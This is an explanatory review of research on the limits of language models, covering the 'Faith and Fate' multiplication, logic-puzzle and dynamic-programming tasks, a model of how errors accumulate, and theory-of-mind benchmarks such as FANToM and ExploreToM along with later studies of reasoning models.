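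The researchers describe each problem as a computation graph. Each value in the calculation is a node, with arrows pointing to it from the values it depends on. To work out 7 × 49 by hand, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and puts the 34 before the 3 to get 343. The longest chain runs from the digits through 63, the carried 6 and 34 to 343, so this simplified graph has a depth of four. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and also wider, which means more values to track at once.

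There were three tasks:

- Multiplication of whole numbers with up to five digits each.
- Logic puzzles about a row of houses, with clues such as "Arnold is in the third house". The solver has to fill in a table of who lives where, which car they own and so on.
- A dynamic programming problem, in which the answer to a large problem builds on stored answers to smaller ones. Given a list of numbers, the solver picks those with the highest total, without picking two neighbours.

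For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5, with a total of 8. An efficient method works backwards from the end. If $a_i$ is the number at position $i$ and $d_i$ is the best total from there onwards, then

$$d_i = \max(d_{i+1},\ a_i + d_{i+2},\ 0)$$

The solver either skips the number, or takes it and skips the next one. For this list, the best totals from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8.

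The tests took place between January and May 2023, and the scores apply to the models of that period. ChatGPT answered 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems correctly, and GPT-4 answered 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Worked examples in the prompt did not change this trend.

To test whether the models had seen too few such problems, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 number lists and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out each step (a "scratchpad") gave the same result. They also trained GPT-3 on multiplication far past the point where its accuracy levelled off, because other networks had sometimes begun to generalize late in training. This cost $90,000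 over two runs and did not improve its accuracy on larger problems.

### Matching fragments seen in training

Dziri and colleagues conclude from these failures that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they saw in training rather than learning a general procedure. They offer three kinds of evidence.

First, models often got parts of a wrong answer right, and these were the parts that a shortcut can produce. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit can often be guessed from their first digits. Second, when the fine-tuned model answered a test problem correctly, the partial calculations it needed had appeared in the training data much more often than when it failed. Third, correct answers often followed mistakes in the written steps. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size that was not in the training data, 82.3%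 of the correct final answers came after at least one such mistake.

The link with training frequency is a correlation, and the paper says only that pattern matching "may be the cause". Two later studies of a different kind of problem suggest the same explanation. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained models on facts about invented people. The models could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but they nearly always failed to give "the birthday of X's friend" for people left out of the training examples that combined such facts.

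*Composition Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, failed to combine facts it had correctly retrieved in 88.9% of cases, but the sample was only 36 cases. When the prompt supplied all the facts, accuracy was 94–97% on chains of spatial relations and zero on chains of sums, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to combine steps. Neither study shows that the largest models have the same weakness.

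### How errors accumulate

The third argument in "Faith and Fate" is mathematical. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and mistakes occur independently. The chance that every step is right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 200 steps it is 13%. Greater reliability slows the decline but does not stop it. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

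A wrong step does not always ruin the answer, and Dziri and colleagues allow for this in their treatment of repeated steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step, $c$ the highest chance of getting back to the right value after an error, and $s_n$ the chance of being right after $n$ steps. Then

$$s_n \le (1 - \varepsilon - c)\, s_{n-1} + c$$

As the number of steps grows, this upper limit on success approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. The researchers assume that $c$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, since a wrong intermediate value rarely leads to the right result by chance. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.01%, the limit is about 1%, so attempts at long problems almost always fail. With the same error rate and a recovery rate of 9%, the limit is 90%.

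The argument therefore depends mainly on its assumption about recovery. A model that checks its work and corrects mistakes has a much higher $c$ than one that recovers only by luck. Many of the correct multiplications in the paper's own data also came after wrong steps, which suggests that recovery was not always rare.

Errors at different steps may not be independent, even if the model never checks its work. A model might misunderstand a rule in 1% of problems and get every step of those wrong, but make no mistakes in the other 99%. Its average reliability per step would still be 99%, but it would solve 99% of the 100-step problems instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Tools also change the calculation. A model that writes and runs a short multiplication program leaves the digits to the computer, so its own work hardly grows with the length of the numbers.

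"Faith and Fate" states that telling a model to write out its steps cannot solve the problem, because the model still produces one word after another without an overall view. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. According to Ku, training that rewards only correct final answers was enough to produce backtracking and self-questioning, the behaviours that would raise $c$. *RFEval* (2026), which tampers with models' reasoning, finds that they sometimes correct an error on the way to an answer without writing the correction down, especially in tasks with strict logical constraints. *RFEval* counts this as a fault because the written reasoning no longer explains the answer, but it is a recovery when calculating how errors accumulate.

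Ku also found that turning off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered their scores on the law school test by up to 8 points, mostly in logical reasoning. Yet two small models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning scored only 53% and 56% on the newest test, while the larger model scored 99%. Writing steps that look right was not enough for the small models, much as scratchpads were not enough for GPT-3. However, a law school question takes far fewer steps than a long multiplication, and none of these later studies repeats the three tasks from 2023.

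## Generated stories and conversations as tests of theory of mind

A model can do well on a fixed set of belief stories without being able to follow beliefs in general, as the version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi showed. Small changes to a familiar story can reveal the same weakness. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it, so she should expect chocolate. In 2023 the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and models that had passed the standard version still predicted that Sam would believe the label.

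Published stories also end up in training data. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a related problem they call "training away", in which a company trains its model on the questions it got wrong, raising the score without changing how the model works. They compare this to learning multiplication by adding the answer to each missed problem to a list.

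Sclar helped build two tests that make such shortcuts harder to use. FANToM uses conversations in which people miss part of what the others say, and ExploreToM generates new stories that target a particular model's weaknesses.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) argue that written stories reveal too much about what characters know. A narrator may mention that Carlos did not see the apple move, but people rarely say such things in conversation. The researchers therefore had an OpenAI model write 256 small-talk conversations, which paid workers checked. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her new golden retriever, and then Kailey comes back.

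The model reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and answers six types of question:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (in the model's own words)
- Does Kailey believe it is a golden retriever, or does she not know? (a choice of two answers)
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed?
- Does David know the correct answer? (yes or no, repeated for each person)
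- Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this?
- Does Sally know this? (yes or no, repeated for each person)

All six questions depend on who was present when Linda described the dog. The wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that merely matches words will answer incorrectly. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" if the model answers only some of these questions correctly.

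In June 2023, GPT-4 scored about 90 out of 100 on the last type of question, but it answered every linked question correctly in only 26.6% of sets, even when told to reason step by step. In October, the same version scored 14.8%. Llama-2 Chat scored 0.4%, a smaller model fine-tuned on other FANToM conversations scored 53.7%, and people scored 87.5%.

This comparison somewhat favours the people, who were computer science graduate students. They got 28 of 32 sets right (87.5%) and did not have to answer the yes-or-no questions, which the researchers considered redundant. Requiring every answer in a set to be right also lowers scores. A model that answers each of five questions correctly 80% of the time would pass only 33% of sets if its mistakes were independent. Still, these differences are too small to explain most of the gap.

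### A small language for stories

FANToM is a fixed collection, so later models could train on it. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead built a program that can keep producing new stories. Meta AI published the paper on 12 December 2024, and a conference version followed at ICLR in 2025. The ExploreToM figures below come from the December 2024 version.

The program builds plots from a short list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, change an object (by salting an apple, for example), and talk in private or in front of everyone present. Each action changes three records:

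$$a(w, b_1, b_2) = (w', b_1', b_2')$$

Here $w$ is the real state of the world, $b_1$ is what each person believes about it, and $b_2$ is what each person thinks every other person believes. The researchers wrote the rules for these changes by hand. If Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone in the kitchen learns she has left and knows that the others there know it too. Everyone elsewhere still believes she is in the kitchen.

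Many actions affect beliefs in the same way, so one rule can cover them all. Peeling an apple and coating it in chocolate are both visible changes, while poisoning it is an invisible one. A language model can therefore suggest new variations without anyone writing new rules.

An action can also have a secret witness, or someone present can be too distracted to notice it. SymbolicToM could not represent either case.

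### One story from plot to prose

One of the paper's examples is about a prototype in a study room.

1. A language model suggests the characters, rooms, object and containers together, which helps to avoid odd combinations such as an apple in a bottle. Here the containers are a metal filing cabinet and a wooden chest.
2. The program assembles a plot. David and Sarah enter the study room, Sarah moves the prototype to the cabinet, and David leaves. Mark then enters and moves the prototype to the chest.
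3. The program updates everyone's beliefs after each action. At the end, Sarah and Mark believe the prototype is in the chest, and David believes it is in the cabinet. Sarah also knows that David missed the move, so she expects him to look in the cabinet.
4. The program turns these records into questions with correct answers, without using a language model. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet and Mark in the chest. But it also answered that Sarah would look in the cabinet, although she was in the room when Mark moved the prototype.
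5. A language model rewrites the plot as prose, one action at a time. In the finished story, Mark is excited about his latest idea when he moves the prototype.

Sarah's belief is true, so a test limited to false beliefs would have missed GPT-4o's mistake. If David had secretly watched Mark, the program would update David's belief about the object's location to the chest but leave the others expecting him to look in the cabinet.

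A language model also checks each rewritten action and rejects wording that makes any character's beliefs unclear. Only about 40% of stories passed on the first attempt. Rewriting raised Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 12 points to 61%, partly because the prose sometimes stated what a character knew. The researchers therefore tested models on the bare plots and used the prose only for training.

### Searching for stories that a model fails

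There are far too many possible plots to try them all. The program extends plots three actions at a time, and gives each unfinished plot $s$ a score:

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s), \qquad h(s) = \alpha\,(1 - q)$$

The first part of a plot's score, $g(s)$, is the share of questions about the plot that the target model answers correctly. The second part depends on $q$, the share of random continuations that meet the user's conditions, such as having three characters. The program extends the plots with the lowest scores first.

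Sclar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and tried 50 continuations of each plot. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions about one plot correctly, and 40 of the 50 continuations meet the conditions. The plot's score is 0.60 + 0.02 = 0.62. A second plot, with 40% correct answers and 10 continuations that meet the conditions, scores 0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48. The program extends the second plot first because its score is lower.

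This is a version of A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route. It is not guaranteed to find the best answer here, as A* usually is, because accuracy can rise or fall as a story grows and the program tries only some of the possible next steps. Compared with the simpler method of generating many stories and keeping the hardest, A* found stories that were only two percentage points harder with the same number of tests, though they were 1.6 actions shorter on average.

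### What the low scores mean

The researchers tested three models on 18 combinations of actions, with 90 stories for each. They chose the stories separately for each model. The table shows accuracy on first-order questions, and the averages give each combination equal weight.

| Model | Lowest combination | Average | Highest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 38% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0% | 30% | 75% |
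| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 25% | 53% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 9% and the 0% for Llama, which are results for the worst combination of actions on stories the program had selected because the model failed them. They show where a model is weak, but not how often it would fail on ordinary stories.

The table cannot be used to rank the models either, because each was tested on different stories. Some weaknesses were specific to one model. In a sample that also included second-order questions, GPT-4o answered 61% of questions correctly on stories chosen to be hard for it, 68% on those chosen for Llama and 74% on those chosen for Mixtral.

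Many of the failures had little to do with differences between characters' beliefs. About half the questions had the same answer whichever character they were about, so a model only needed to keep track of events. GPT-4o scored 37% on these and 58% on the questions where the answer depended on the character. The other two models showed the same pattern. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models lack a basic skill that theory of mind requires. The result also means that a low ExploreToM score does not measure theory of mind alone.

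The stories were clear enough for people to follow. In a check of 100 questions about 12 plots, human answers matched the program's on 99%. For the prose versions, agreement was 89%, probably because the rewriting had made some details ambiguous.

### Training on generated stories

Sclar and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 79,700 questions about generated stories without secret witnesses or distracted characters. They then tested it on five existing benchmarks.

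| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score, out of 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gain on Hi-ToM, which tests several levels of beliefs about beliefs, is 29 points in the paper's table but 27 in its main text. The model's score on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, fell from 69% to 67%.

The improvement was largest where the benchmark most resembled the training data. ToMi's characters only enter, leave and move objects, and Hi-ToM adds some communication. ExploreToM covers all of these actions. The training did not help with FANToM's conversations, which the researchers attribute to their length, since they can be more than three times as long as the longest training stories. The result is better than the GPT-3 model's after training only on ToMi, because the gains extended beyond a single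 benchmark, but it is not evidence of a general ability.

When the program combined ToMi's actions at random, only 13% to 32% of the stories had any question that might require theory of mind, depending on the number of characters and moves. Training on a higher share of stories with such questions improved results on ToMi. Sclar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training text, such as news articles, has the same shortage.

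### Keeping several guesses in mind

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) returned to helping a model while it answers, as SymbolicToM had done. Their method, thought-tracing, keeps four plain-language guesses about a character's mind. If David opens one cabinet after another, one guess might be that he thinks there is a cup in the next one. After each action, a language model updates the guesses and rates how likely the action would be if each were true. Ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 would become weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15. When a few guesses have most of the weight, the program draws a new set of four according to the weights, so low-weight guesses tend to disappear. The model then answers the question using the story and a summary of the guesses. This raised GPT-4o's score on complete FANToM sets from 11.1%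 to 41.5%, and to 54.7% with step-by-step reasoning. On a benchmark about people searching a home, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47% to 44%, but adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 58%.

### Are newer models better?

Researchers disagree about how much better reasoning models are at theory of mind. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. All did almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories. On 14 new questions based on Ullman's alterations, Claude earned 10 points with reasoning and 7 without.

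No model fully solved two of the alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. Adu would see the flower when he came back, but Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such questions require picturing the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that spelling out the physical facts, such as what a transparent bag lets people see, removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories, which suggests that part of the problem is physical knowledge. Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

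De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and doubt that it gives them a new kind of ability. They acknowledge that their study cannot measure the size of the effect. For broader evidence, they reuse the 2025 benchmark results of Kim and colleagues, who had interpreted them less favourably, concluding that reasoning models do not consistently beat ordinary models told to think step by step.

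On a reworded version of ToMi, GPT-4o scored 38.5% on questions about false beliefs and 80.5% on questions about true ones. OpenAI's o1, set to its highest reasoning effort, scored 97% and 49%. Its average was higher, but it often attributed a false belief to a character who knew the truth, the same mistake GPT-4o made about Sarah.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) found a clearer improvement using tasks in which models had to act on what they and others knew. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks, while newer ones matched people at modelling what others knew. Even leading models failed to model their own knowledge unless they could write out their reasoning.

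The results for open-weight models are weaker. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two endings of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the...". Only 14 of the 41 reliably took account of what the character had seen. The best, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight points for each tenfold increase in size, but seven additional models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, scored no higher than 73.4%.

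This does not contradict Ackerman's result, because Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models and did not let the models they tested reason before answering. They also found that the word "thinks" made both people and models more likely to expect a false belief. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect of wording in OLMo 2 13B and the Pythia models, so phrasing can affect these scores much as prompt format affects other scores.

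### What would count as a theory of mind?

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that correct answers are not enough to show a theory of mind. They see a theory of mind as a single model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which should work across situations and be able to both predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions.

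The researchers gave GPT-4o a story about Jason, who can take fruit from a nearby box or walk about 50 steps to a basket. They varied what the containers held, what Jason believed they held and which fruit he liked. GPT-4o's predictions were close to those of a simple model of human reasoning. The researchers then changed the fruit to film genres and the walk to a wait, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. The logic was the same, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its guesses about what Jason wanted correlated at 0.18. Within each setting, the beliefs and desires it inferred from an action often did not fit its own predictions of how people would act.

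This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not apply one consistent set of rules. But the researchers expected correlations close to 1 without checking whether people would reach them, and a person might reasonably treat a short walk and a long wait differently. They also tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so the claim in their title does not extend to reasoning models.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the same answers as people and using the same kind of computation to reach them. Most claims that models have a theory of mind rely on matching answers, while most claims that they lack one are about the computation. Hu and colleagues prefer to study the computation, but they warn that harder tests tend to add other demands, such as remembering more characters or a longer text. ExploreToM's results on questions that only require tracking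 events are a good example of this problem.

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, raise a different objection. In everyday life, people have to notice that someone else's beliefs matter before they can work out what those beliefs are. A question such as "Where does Anne think the keys are?" removes the first step. When Wagner and colleagues asked models what order of belief each FANToM and Hi-ToM question required, GPT-4o was nearly perfect and GPT-4o-mini did well, but GPT-3.5 struggled. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test logic, and they call for tests in which the model takes part in the interaction.

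*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) also separates predicting what a character will do from planning how to change someone's mind, which requires a conversation with that person. Sclar's SymmToM came closer to testing such planning in 2022, since its agents had to act on what others knew. Wagner and colleagues cite it as one of the few interactive tests, but consider its simplified, fixed world too limited.
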